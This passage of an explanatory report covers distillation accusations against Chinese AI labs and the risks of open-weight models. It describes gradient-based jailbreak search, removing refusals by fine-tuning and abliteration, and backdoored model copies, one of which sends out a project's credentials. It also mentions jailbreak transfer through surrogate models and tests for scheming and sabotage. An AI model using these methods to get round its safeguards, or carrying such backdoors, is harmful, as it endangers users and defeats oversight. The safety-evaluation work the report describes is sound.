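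Some independent evidence about K3 comes from the researchers who extracted hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. They asked open-weight models 90 questions and gave them the first few words of the captured traces. The Indian Express reports that K3 often continued in a way strikingly similar to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Inkling, from Thinking Machines, and a DeepSeek model did not resemble Claude in this way. According to The Stack's *Stolen valor*, the research also implicated GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to investigate the attack on its servers.

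The researchers say they "cannot causally establish distillation". K3 might have picked up Claude's style from text that other people posted online, although Inkling and the DeepSeek model were probably trained on some of that text too. The resemblance is a reason to suspect that K3 learned from hidden traces or close imitations of them, but it doesn't show how much worse K3 would have been without them.

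### Checking the US government's list

In September 2026 three US agencies made the broadest accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. It also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure omits the cost of distilled data.

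The advisory lists twelve models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. At least eight of them came out after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025: Claude 3.7 in February 2025, two previews of Gemini 2.5 that spring, Claude Sonnet 4 in May, Grok 4 in July, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the period the advisory gives for the distillation.

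The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated V3 several times during 2025 and released a new R1 in May. Even that R1 came out before four of the eight models, so the list can't be right as written.

DeepSeek could still have distilled GPT-4 or GPT-4o in time for both original releases. But neither model wrote a long hidden trace before answering, and the list omits o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that did and was available before R1. The list therefore provides no evidence that the original R1 learned to reason from an American model's hidden traces.

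The claim about Kimi K3 fits the timeline more easily. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic introduced in June 2026. Moonshot then had little more than a month before K3's release, which could be enough time to fine-tune a model but not to train a large one from scratch.

The advisory also uses "distillation" loosely. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use. It also counts MiniMax's use of Claude Code, a programming assistant, for internal software work as distillation. That use may have broken Anthropic's terms, but using an assistant to write software isn't training a model on the assistant's output.

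### How much copying explains

People were using "distillation" loosely before the advisory. In *The RLHF Book*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, distinguishes two senses of the word. In the original technical sense, a student model learns from a teacher model through a specific training method, usually by matching the teacher's probabilities. Developers now also use the word for almost any training on a stronger model's outputs. A claim that a company "distilled" Claude can therefore mean that it trained on a few thousand of Claude's grades, millions of coding sessions or a large collection of stolen reasoning traces.

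CNAS argues that the amount of data alone shows that distillation matters. It cites Lambert's estimate that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on only 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS concludes that the extracted data would exceed R1's fine-tuning dataset "by orders of magnitude" even if it were split among the three companies.

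An equal split would give each company about 8 to 21 times as much data as R1's fine-tuning set, which is closer to one order of magnitude than to several. The real split was also very unequal. Lambert's estimate implies roughly 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives these totals:

| Company | Exchanges Anthropic reported | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.8 billion |
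| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 32 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 122 to 325 billion |

DeepSeek's share is smaller than R1's fine-tuning set, so it doesn't support the idea that DeepSeek built a whole model out of Claude's answers. It could still have been useful, especially if DeepSeek used Claude to grade attempts. The totals for Moonshot and MiniMax are large enough to matter a great deal. All three figures could be too low, because Anthropic can count only what it detected on its own service.

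CNAS also argues that such a large effort would be "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation didn't benefit these companies. The effort shows that the companies expected to gain something, but not that they gained a lot. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost $4 million. A company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model could reasonably pay that for a small improvement.

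There are better arguments that the effect is large. American companies' computers generate the data, so Chinese developers need fewer of the advanced chips they have difficulty buying. Once one Chinese company has improved its model, others can learn from that model without further access to American services. CNAS also quotes a researcher at Fudan University who said that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts", and cites Epoch's finding that distillation meaningfully improved public models on particular benchmarks.

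Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for powerful computers, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times' account of the Reuters review. Chinese models come closer to American ones on scientific and programming tests than on abstract puzzles. CNAS accepts that this could mean science and programming are easier to distil, or that Chinese companies with limited resources chose to work on the most profitable skills.

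China's Ministry of Commerce said on 9 September that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a common and neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Moonshot had denied in July that it created K3 by distillation. In private talks that month, Chinese officials told American officials that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment, The Straits Times reports.

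The ministry is right about the technique, but that doesn't answer the claims about fake accounts, because a company can use a legitimate method on data it obtained by fraud. Proof of fraud also would not show that the data made much difference to a model.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to cheap models that perform nearly as well as theirs. Anthropic has also long supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and argues that Chinese progress seems to discredit those restrictions only because people overlook distillation. It says this progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but gives no measurement. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, which publishes open models, defends distillation as important to open-source development. The Decoder mocks Google and OpenAI for complaining about data theft, alluding to how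 AI companies gathered their own training data, but even if the complaint is hypocritical, that doesn't affect whether their figures are accurate.

### Evidence that would settle the size of the effect

The most direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS says outsiders can't do this for the accused companies' models because they lack the original model, the company's other training data and the distilled replies, and because a full-scale comparison would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

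Researchers could answer part of the question with a smaller experiment. They could train three versions of one open-weight model, one with no teacher, one on ordinary answers and one on exact traces, then give each the same kind of reinforcement learning. If the version with no teacher needed 10,000 steps to reach a given score, the version trained on answers 4,000 and the version trained on traces 3,000, ordinary answers would have saved 6,000 steps and hidden traces only 1,000 more. If the version with no teacher never reached that score, distillation would have improved the model's final performance as well as saving computing power.

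The results would apply only to models and tasks like those in the experiment. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with larger student models, because a weak student may benefit from a teacher in ways that a strong one doesn't. They should also test distillation through grading, which may matter more for long programming tasks than copying text does.

Watching what happens after providers block extraction would be cheaper but less reliable. If Chinese developers then fell further behind, that would suggest they had depended on extraction. But on 16 November the US government announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips, which could slow these developers down at the same time.

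The accusers could provide better evidence. If Anthropic has kept records of the 16 million exchanges, it could let independent researchers train an open model on each company's share and measure how much it improves. The researchers would have to protect other customers' data and keep the resulting models private. They still wouldn't know how MiniMax or Moonshot filtered the replies or what else they trained on, but they could estimate how useful those exchanges were for training.

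## What published weights let an attacker do

Someone who downloads a model's weights has the whole model, while a company that trains on its answers gets a new model that imitates only part of it. With the weights, an attacker can calculate how the model would respond to changes in a prompt, retrain it, run it without its developer's filters, and pass on an altered version. They may also learn how to attack related models whose weights they don't have.

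### Searching for harmful prompts

People who try to jailbreak a hosted model mostly have to guess. They write a prompt, read the reply, change the wording and try again. They learn very little from a refusal about which change would have come closer to working.

Weights make this search much more efficient because they let an attacker calculate gradients. The attacker chooses a score for how close the model is to complying. The gradient shows how that score would respond to a small change in each of the numbers that represent the prompt. If one token's list of numbers is e and another's is e′, the estimated effect of swapping them is

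change ≈ g · (e′ − e)

where g is the gradient, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. In this invented example, each token has only two numbers, the current token is (1, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2).

| Replacement token | Difference from the current token | Estimated change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 0) | +0.5 |
| (1, 3) | (0, 2) | −0.4 |
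| (0, 0) | (−1, −1) | −0.3 |

Only the token (2, 1) looks worth trying. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a passage of 20 tokens allows almost 640,000 single swaps. Someone who sees only a hosted model's replies would have to try them one at a time, but an attacker with the weights can rank them all with a single gradient calculation. The ranking is approximate because swapping a token is a large change, so the attacker still has to test the top-ranked candidates.

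In 2023 Zou and colleagues published a well-known method of this kind, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. Some of these strings also worked on models whose weights weren't public. But *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* reports that five such strings often failed in a small test on two models. The strings could also distort the answer. One contained a programming term for a table, and the model sometimes replied with a table.

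Attackers can often succeed with prompts alone, without using gradients. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) attacked eight open-weight models this way in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a study for the technology company Cisco. Single prompts succeeded 13% of the time on average, while conversations that led the model towards a harmful request over several messages succeeded 64% of the time. The rates for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b were 6% and 40%, and those for Mistral Large 2 were 22% and 93%.

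The conversational attacks succeeded 26% of the time against Google's Gemma 3, the lowest rate of any model tested. Chang and colleagues link this to Google's emphasis on safety, but they tested a version with only one billion parameters, far smaller than the other models, and it may have been too weak to give the harmful answers. A language model judged which attacks had succeeded, so some of the results could be wrong. Cisco also sells the testing product that the study used.

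A provider that hosted these models without extra filters would face the same attacks. Gradients are most useful against a model that resists ordinary persuasion, because an attacker can use them to find strange strings that nobody would think to try. But for someone who holds the weights, changing the model is usually easier than changing the prompt.

### Removing safety training

The team that removed Llama 2's refusals for less than $200 used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of extra ones. For a table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, LoRA might train two narrow tables of 4,096 × 8 each. That is 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4% as many. By using LoRA with a compressed copy of the model, the team could retrain a 70-billion-parameter model on one graphics chip.

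The original model refused 618 of 783 harmful requests, and the altered one refused 3. The altered model's scores on two general tests rose slightly, from 0.62 to 0.63 and from 0.82 to 0.83, so it had lost no measurable ability. The Llama 2 researchers also tried a simple prompting trick on a different set of requests. The original model still refused 30% to 50% of the time, while the altered models never refused. A program counted refusals by looking for typical phrases, so a useless answer could be counted as compliance.

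*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, later used a stricter measure that also considers how specific and convincing a harmful answer is. The researchers tested an open-weight model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 and three hosted models that customers could fine-tune: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The highest harmfulness score before fine-tuning was 6%. After the researchers fine-tuned each model to give in to a particular jailbreak, all four scored above 80%.

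Their results also show that a low refusal rate can mislead. One version of the R1 model scored over 93% and refused only 1.7% of requests, but it had stopped reasoning and its answers were much worse.

The full study, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), found that as few as ten harmful examples among thousands of harmless ones could remove almost all refusals from two open models with 8 billion parameters. Several newer models were easier to corrupt than older ones. Three of the four OpenAI models tested for general knowledge kept roughly their original scores, while GPT-4.1 mini lost some ability. The researchers conclude that releasing any model that others can fine-tune also releases its "evil twin", which is just as capable but will help with anything.

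Abliteration, the procedure hobbyists use to remove refusals, edits the model's weights directly. A model's internal numbers differ in a fairly consistent way between requests it refuses and requests it answers. If that difference lies along one direction, an attacker can edit the weights so that the model no longer uses it. Suppose the internal numbers are (3, 4) and the second carries the refusal. The edit changes them to (3, 0).

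According to *Fool's Gold* (2026), refusal in newer models involves several directions and varies with the type of request, and a poor choice of examples can make the edit fail. Hobbyists have responded with versions of the edit that remove several directions. The paper also describes a training method that removes refusals using a single prompt, with no sample answer.

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) used 20 harmless chemistry tasks to test whether abliteration had damaged Llama 3.3 70B. It concludes that any loss in performance was probably small compared with what further training could add, but its estimate of that ratio is very uncertain.

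Developers have tried to make safety training harder to remove. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested five such safeguards on Llama 3.1 8B. All five made fine-tuning attacks less successful but left the model vulnerable to abliteration. With the best combination of defences, fine-tuning attacks still succeeded 43% of the time and abliteration 67%. By contrast, the safety training in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) resisted abliteration, but fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations removed it.

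People can weaken a model's safety training by accident. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) warns that organisations may reuse fine-tuned models from public sites without repeating the original safety training. A company might choose such a model because it writes good code, without knowing that it refuses fewer harmful requests than the original.

### What a provider can still control

The FAR.AI results show that hosted models can also lose their refusals if the provider offers fine-tuning. Publishing the weights of such a model gives attackers less new ability than publishing those of a model customers can't fine-tune. Access to weights still differs from access to hosted fine-tuning in several ways.

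| | Fine-tuning through a provider | Fine-tuning downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Average job in the full FAR.AI study | $50 and 1.5 to 4 hours | 15 minutes on advanced chips |
| Screening of training data | Possible | None |
| Filtering of the altered model's answers | Possible | Only if the user wants it |
| Ending access after misuse | Possible | Impossible |

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes removing safeguards as far cheaper when the weights are public. Running even eight chips for 15 minutes would cost $6, assuming $3 per chip-hour. But the open models in the FAR.AI study were small, and larger ones would take longer. A cost of $50 would deter very few people who wanted to cause serious harm, so the provider's remaining control matters more than the price.

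OpenAI and Amazon, which hosted Claude 3 Haiku, screened customers' training data, but Murphy and colleagues got past the screening by hiding harmful examples among harmless ones. Diluting the data weakened the attack. They could measure this effect on Google's service because it did no screening. Training on harmful examples alone made Gemini 1.5 Flash about 50 percentage points more harmful than training on the diluted mixture. For the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, the difference was only 10 to 20 points.

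In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy and colleagues say that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped their attacks on the hosted models, but they expect more sophisticated attacks to get past such filters.

Someone who runs downloaded weights can leave out the provider's filters. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in joint guidance for businesses that a provider's safeguards are then "no longer universally enforceable", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

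An attacker who runs the weights privately can also fail as often as necessary. Suppose each attempt to jailbreak a hosted model has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failure has a 1% chance of getting the account closed. The attacker then has about a 9% chance of succeeding before losing the account. With ten accounts, the chance rises to about 61%, so the bans slow down a persistent attacker but don't reliably stop one. If each attempt on downloaded weights has the same 0.1% chance, an attacker who makes 5,000 attempts has about a 99% chance of at least one success.

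### Altered copies with backdoors

Attackers can distribute backdoors in altered models, which many people download for ordinary reasons, such as to get one fine-tuned for programming. *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models* (Schneier, 2026) cites an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor using a public dataset and a rented chip, at almost no cost. The company began with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and then used a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

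ProjectDiscovery ran the larger model inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. The model answered ordinary requests normally, but when the trigger appeared, it sent out the project's credentials. The model contained only the web address of the harmful instructions, so whoever controlled that address could change the attack months after a victim installed the model.

A backdoor can also occupy a tiny part of a model. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied a kind of memory found in some recent open-weight models. The model looks up short sequences of tokens in a large table, and a gate, a number between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the retrieved values affect the rest of the calculation. This kind of memory suits a backdoor because the same trigger always retrieves the same entries.

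In a small experimental model, the attacker's chosen behaviour appeared 96.6% of the time with the trigger and 0.1% of the time without it. Restoring the original memory values or closing the gates reduced the attack's success rate to at most 0.32%, which is good evidence that the backdoor worked through the memory.

An attack on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next changed 0.019% of its parameters so that a trigger would make it give harmful answers. On two standard sets of harmful requests, the altered model gave harmful answers 47.8% and 64.0% of the time with the trigger, and 0.9% and 0.0% of the time without it. A separate altered copy was trained for each set, so the figures don't show how often a single copy would give harmful answers on both.

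This backdoor, which turns off refusals, is of little use to people who run the model themselves, since they could remove the refusals altogether. It would be more useful to an attacker if a business used the altered copy in its own chatbot. Anyone who knew the trigger could then get harmful answers from the chatbot, while the model would refuse normally in the business's tests.

A backdoor's trigger can be a concept instead of a fixed phrase. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher describes planting the same backdoor in five open models with one small fine-tune each. The models had to recognise the trigger concept from many small cues, so a defender would have no single string to search for. The researcher found such triggers harder to train than phrases.

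A reader of Schneier's blog asked whether any of this was worse than downloading unverified software. Another replied that an expert can look for anomalies by reading a program's code but not by reading weights, and that nobody can try every possible prompt. The comparison is more helpful for checking that a file is the original. Fogel and colleagues provide a program that detects their tampering before the model loads. Microsoft and NVIDIA say that no amount of behavioral testing can establish what a file is, and they recommend cryptographic signatures.

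A developer's signature proves only that nobody has changed the developer's file. It doesn't help people who want a modified version and have to trust whoever made it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a scanner for backdoors, which could eventually help these users.

Closed models can also contain backdoors, and their users have even less opportunity to check. But an outsider can't change the provider's copy without breaking into its systems or tampering with its training data. With an open model, the outsider only needs to persuade people to download an altered copy. The original developer can't find these backdoors by testing before release, because nobody has planted them yet.

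### Attacks that carry over to other models

An attacker can also use an open model to prepare attacks on a hosted one. In 2023, *Model Leeching*, a paper from the AI security company Mindgard, tested this on ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo. The researchers had ChatGPT answer a large public set of questions about short passages, for about $50. They then trained RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller open model, on the answers. The copy gave exactly the same answer as ChatGPT 73% of the time.

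The researchers developed an attack on the copy, where they faced no rate limits or monitoring, and then used it on ChatGPT. This raised the attack's success rate by 11 percent compared with developing it on ChatGPT directly. Mindgard doesn't give the starting rate or make clear whether it means percentage points. If the starting rate was 40%, the new rate could be 51% or about 44%. The experiment also covered only one narrow skill, so it shows that a cheap copy can help an attacker but not that it would help with jailbreaks.

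Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on each of 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and collected ten answers to each prompt. A jailbreak was more likely to carry over to another model if it worked reliably on the first one and if the two models represented text in similar ways.

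The similarity score compares how two models represent 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, each model gets a list of the 100 other prompts it represents most similarly to that one. The score is the number of prompts on both lists divided by the number on either. If the lists share 60 prompts, they contain 140 different prompts between them, and the score is 60/140, or 0.43. Jailbreaks carried over well between all the highly similar pairs of models, but they also carried over between some dissimilar pairs, so low similarity doesn't guarantee safety.

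Similar models often come from the same developer and may have had the same safety training, which could explain part of this pattern. A second experiment helps separate the two explanations. Angell and colleagues trained student models on teachers' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, without copying any of the teachers' refusals. The similarity between one student and its teacher, which came from different model families, rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning that their lists went from sharing about 44 prompts in every 100 to about 59.

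Jailbreaks that worked on the students then succeeded more often on the teachers, whether they were existing jailbreaks or new ones the researchers made with the students' gradients. An attacker could therefore prepare without sending the target any suspicious requests before the final attack.

All the models in the study had open weights, and the researchers attacked them without a provider's filters, so the results don't show how often such prompts would work on a hosted service. The researchers also describe earlier evidence on transfer as inconsistent, especially for models with heavy safety training. They recommend separate classifiers as a defence because a developer can update them without changing the model.

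### Publishing one model and hosting its sibling

Some developers publish one model and sell access to a related one. Google, for example, says its open Gemma models are based on the research and technology behind its hosted Gemini models. An attacker may be able to use the published model as a surrogate without first collecting thousands of answers from the hosted one.

Angell and colleagues found that distilling one Llama model into another barely changed how similar the two were. They suggest that models in a family are often already distilled from one another or trained on the same data. If a hosted model and its open sibling are as similar as those Llama models, releasing the sibling gives attackers a surrogate about as good as distillation could produce. Only the developer can measure that similarity, because outsiders don't have the hosted model's internals.

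Before publishing the weights, the developer should use gradients to find jailbreaks for the open model, then try them on the hosted model with and without its filters. If the jailbreaks work only without the filters, the hosted service depends heavily on those filters, and the developer should be cautious about relaxing them for any customer. If the jailbreaks work even with the filters, the developer should repair the hosted service before publication, because attackers will have the open model as a surrogate once its weights are released.

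The risk also depends on what the hosted model can do. If it is no more dangerous than the open model, an attacker gains little by jailbreaking it. The risk from using the open model as a surrogate is greatest when the developer has withheld the hosted model's weights because of abilities the open model lacks.

### Copying without limits

Published weights also remove the obstacles to distillation. Copiers don't need fake accounts, and nobody limits how many answers they collect or hides the reasoning traces from them. Their only limits are computing power and the licence, which may allow distillation anyway.

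Access to an open model's reasoning traces may weaken its developer's efforts to hide a hosted model's reasoning. If the developer taught both models to reason in similar ways, a rival could learn some of those methods from the open one. The traces would probably be less useful if the open model is much weaker than the hosted one.

An attacker can also try to copy a hosted model's dangerous skills by training an open model on its answers. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* tested this with a safeguarded model's answers and reports that even harmless training data improved open models whose refusals the researchers had already removed. A developer that tests its open model only as released could miss this danger, because attackers may later train the model on answers from stronger hosted models that don't exist yet.

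## How weights are tested before publication

The usual test before publication counts how often a model refuses unsafe prompts. Attackers can remove those refusals, so the test can rank a less safe model above a safer one. The table compares two invented models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous questions it is able to answer correctly | 70% | 20% |
| Requests it complies with as released | 2% | 60% |
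| Dangerous questions it answers correctly as released | 1.4% | 12% |
| The same, after an attacker raises compliance to 98% | 68.6% | 19.6% |

The refusal test would favour publishing model A, although A is more than three times as useful as B to an attacker who removes the refusals.

In its study of gpt-oss, OpenAI used a biology test it had built with the company Gryphon Scientific. The test requires long answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. The published version of gpt-oss scored about zero because it always refused. Human experts scored about 20%, and a copy of the model that OpenAI had trained to comply and to get better at biology scored higher than they did.

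### Making gpt-oss as dangerous as possible

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity. They thought it was too far below High in self-improvement for a little more training to matter, so in that area they tested only the released version and one without refusals.

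The testers relied mainly on reinforcement learning. To remove refusals, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities.

For biology, Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss to use a web browser while it reasoned. The training data came from public datasets, OpenAI's private datasets and the data behind Deep Research, OpenAI's hosted research tool. Early experiments had shown that gpt-oss was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for experiments. The researchers therefore used another OpenAI model, o3, to add errors to protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

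For cybersecurity, the researchers gave the model a command line, a set of hacking tools and 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which contestants break into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. The model could search the web, so they blocked sites that contained solutions. They saved the professional-level challenges for the final test, along with five cyber ranges, which are imitation networks where an attacker has to combine several steps, such as finding a password on one machine and using it to reach another.

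The researchers compared the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3 and, in biology, also with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to estimate what an attacker could get from a hosted model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful question into harmless parts. The table shows the results.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models and experts |
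|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how about biological threats | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, but below the expert benchmark of 54% |
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | Lower | About the same as all three open models, and above the experts' 20% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Higher than the open models |
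| Four tests from SecureBio, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Lower | No comparison |
| Cyber ranges, without hints | Both scored zero | No comparison |

The test with unpublished protocols is the best evidence that gpt-oss added to what open models could already do. Biologists with PhDs wrote down 52 protocols that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online, and wrote three questions about each. A model couldn't do well by remembering the answers or looking them up. Even before malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss did significantly better on this test than the other open models.

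The cybersecurity training barely helped. gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals made no difference. It didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues also trained it on a stronger model's successful solutions, and tried having it choose the best of several next actions. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

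An attacker can also let a model try again and again. Wallace and colleagues estimated the chance of at least one success in k attempts as

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success in a single attempt and α shows how far the attempts differ from one another. If they are independent, α is 1. If the model keeps repeating its mistakes, α is smaller. With p = 0.2 and α = 0.5, for instance, 16 attempts are worth only four independent ones, and the chance of success is 59% instead of 97%. Wallace and colleagues calculated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts. Someone attacking a live system would risk alerting its owner long before then.

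SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, helped run its four tests. METR and the researcher Daniel Kang were among those who gave feedback. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but wouldn't significantly advance them. That finding contributed to its decision to publish the weights in August 2025.

### How far to trust the gpt-oss result

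OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High level in biology, but in July 2025, less than a month before it released gpt-oss, it treated another hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as having reached that level. The threshold was therefore probably between the two, and nobody knew how far above o3. The fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests, so the margin of safety in biology could have been small. The margin was larger in cybersecurity, where the model failed every cyber range when given no hints.

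Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss more severely than the other open models, because they didn't have the capacity to fine-tune the others for harm as well. An attacker who fine-tuned a model already available, such as DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2, could probably do more harm with it than the table suggests. This makes it more believable that gpt-oss added little risk.

Such comparisons go out of date quickly. SecureBio's tests don't include Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after it had finished its analysis. Small increases can also add up, as Wallace and colleagues warned. In SecureBio's tests, gpt-oss scored about four points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528. If six open models came out in turn and each scored four points higher than the one before, the sixth would score 24 points higher than the model before the first, although no single release would have looked like a large step.

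The result also depends on how well one team used its budget. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* calls this kind of testing a useful start but considers the relationship between an attacker's resources and the resulting risk "poorly understood". The invented scores below show why a test at one budget isn't enough.

| Spent on malicious fine-tuning | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
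| $10,000 | 44 | 36 |
| $100,000 | 47 | 42 |
| $1 million | 48 | 48 |

Models C and D look equally dangerous when an attacker spends $1 million. But model C has almost stopped improving at that point, while an attacker with $10 million might push model D well above 50. Wallace and colleagues tested one way of spending more when the model answers questions. They had many copies answer each biology question and took the most common answer, but this didn't improve the scores.

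### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Before releasing Inkling on 15 July 2026, Thinking Machines also assessed whether the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It covered many more kinds of harm than OpenAI's study did. Its own tests examined the model's knowledge of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its ability to apply that knowledge in realistic settings. They also included direct requests for harmful content and tasks in which the model used other software. Another set paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Inkling's results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

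Pairing harmful prompts with harmless ones is important because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports scores on FORTRESS, a benchmark that also has harmful and harmless parts. Higher scores appear to be better on both.

| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% |
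| GLM 5.2 | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.6% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.0% | 55.1% |

Claude Fable 5 did best on the harmful requests, but the tradeoff was apparently that it refused many harmless ones. Inkling did well on both. But all these scores are for models with their refusals intact, so they don't help predict what an attacker could do with Inkling's weights.

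Thinking Machines tested variants of Inkling with suppressed refusals and ran a fine-tuning study to bring out its worst-case capabilities. It concluded that the model didn't present a risk of "material uplift" beyond what open models already offered. The model card includes this conclusion but no scores for the altered variants, so the card doesn't show how close the result was. Simon Willison, a software developer who reviews new models, noted that the card was much shorter than he has come to expect from American AI companies.

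Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI looked for harm to vulnerable users, including in conversations about suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research examined whether the model would scheme, recognise that it was being tested or sabotage its work.

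The assessment found that Inkling sometimes complied with a harmful request if the prompt presented it as role-play or approached the subject indirectly. Thinking Machines considers this normal for an open-weight model and advises businesses to add separate filters such as Llama Guard, though attackers can leave these out.

The two assessments differ mainly in depth and breadth.

| | gpt-oss | Inkling |
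|---|---|---|
| Altered versions | One without refusals, and others trained further in biology or cybersecurity | Variants with suppressed refusals, and a fine-tuning study |
| Harms | Biology and cybersecurity in depth, self-improvement briefly | Several types of weapon, cyberattacks, everyday misuse, harm to vulnerable users, loss of control |
| Outside organisations that ran tests | SecureBio | Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI, Apollo Research |
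| Main comparison | o3 and three open-weight models | Existing open-weight models |

OpenAI's study is more useful to other researchers in biology and cybersecurity because it describes the training data, the tests and the failed attempts in detail. Thinking Machines examined harms that OpenAI's study left out, and four organisations with different specialities are less likely to all miss the same problem. Neither case shows how a company behaves when a model fails its tests, because both companies published their weights.

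Axios reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of Inkling's training. Some of Inkling's skills may therefore have come from models that anyone could already download, which makes the low estimate of Inkling's added risk more plausible.

### Why testers need to change the model

Testers who can only send prompts see only the worst behavior they manage to provoke, which may be much less harmful than the worst the model can do. Technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that testers also need full access to measure what the model does after adversarial fine-tuning. They rate such audits and filtering training data as two of the most important ways to manage the risk of open weights, though they describe their ratings as best guesses.

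Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with tampering in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They attacked models that had undergone unlearning, a procedure that tries to remove dangerous knowledge after training. Five of their eleven attacks used prompts, and six altered the weights or activations. The success of the tampering attacks helped to predict how well prompt attacks outside the original set would work, though the predictions tended to overestimate their success. Full access can therefore improve tests of hosted models too, even though their users never get the weights.

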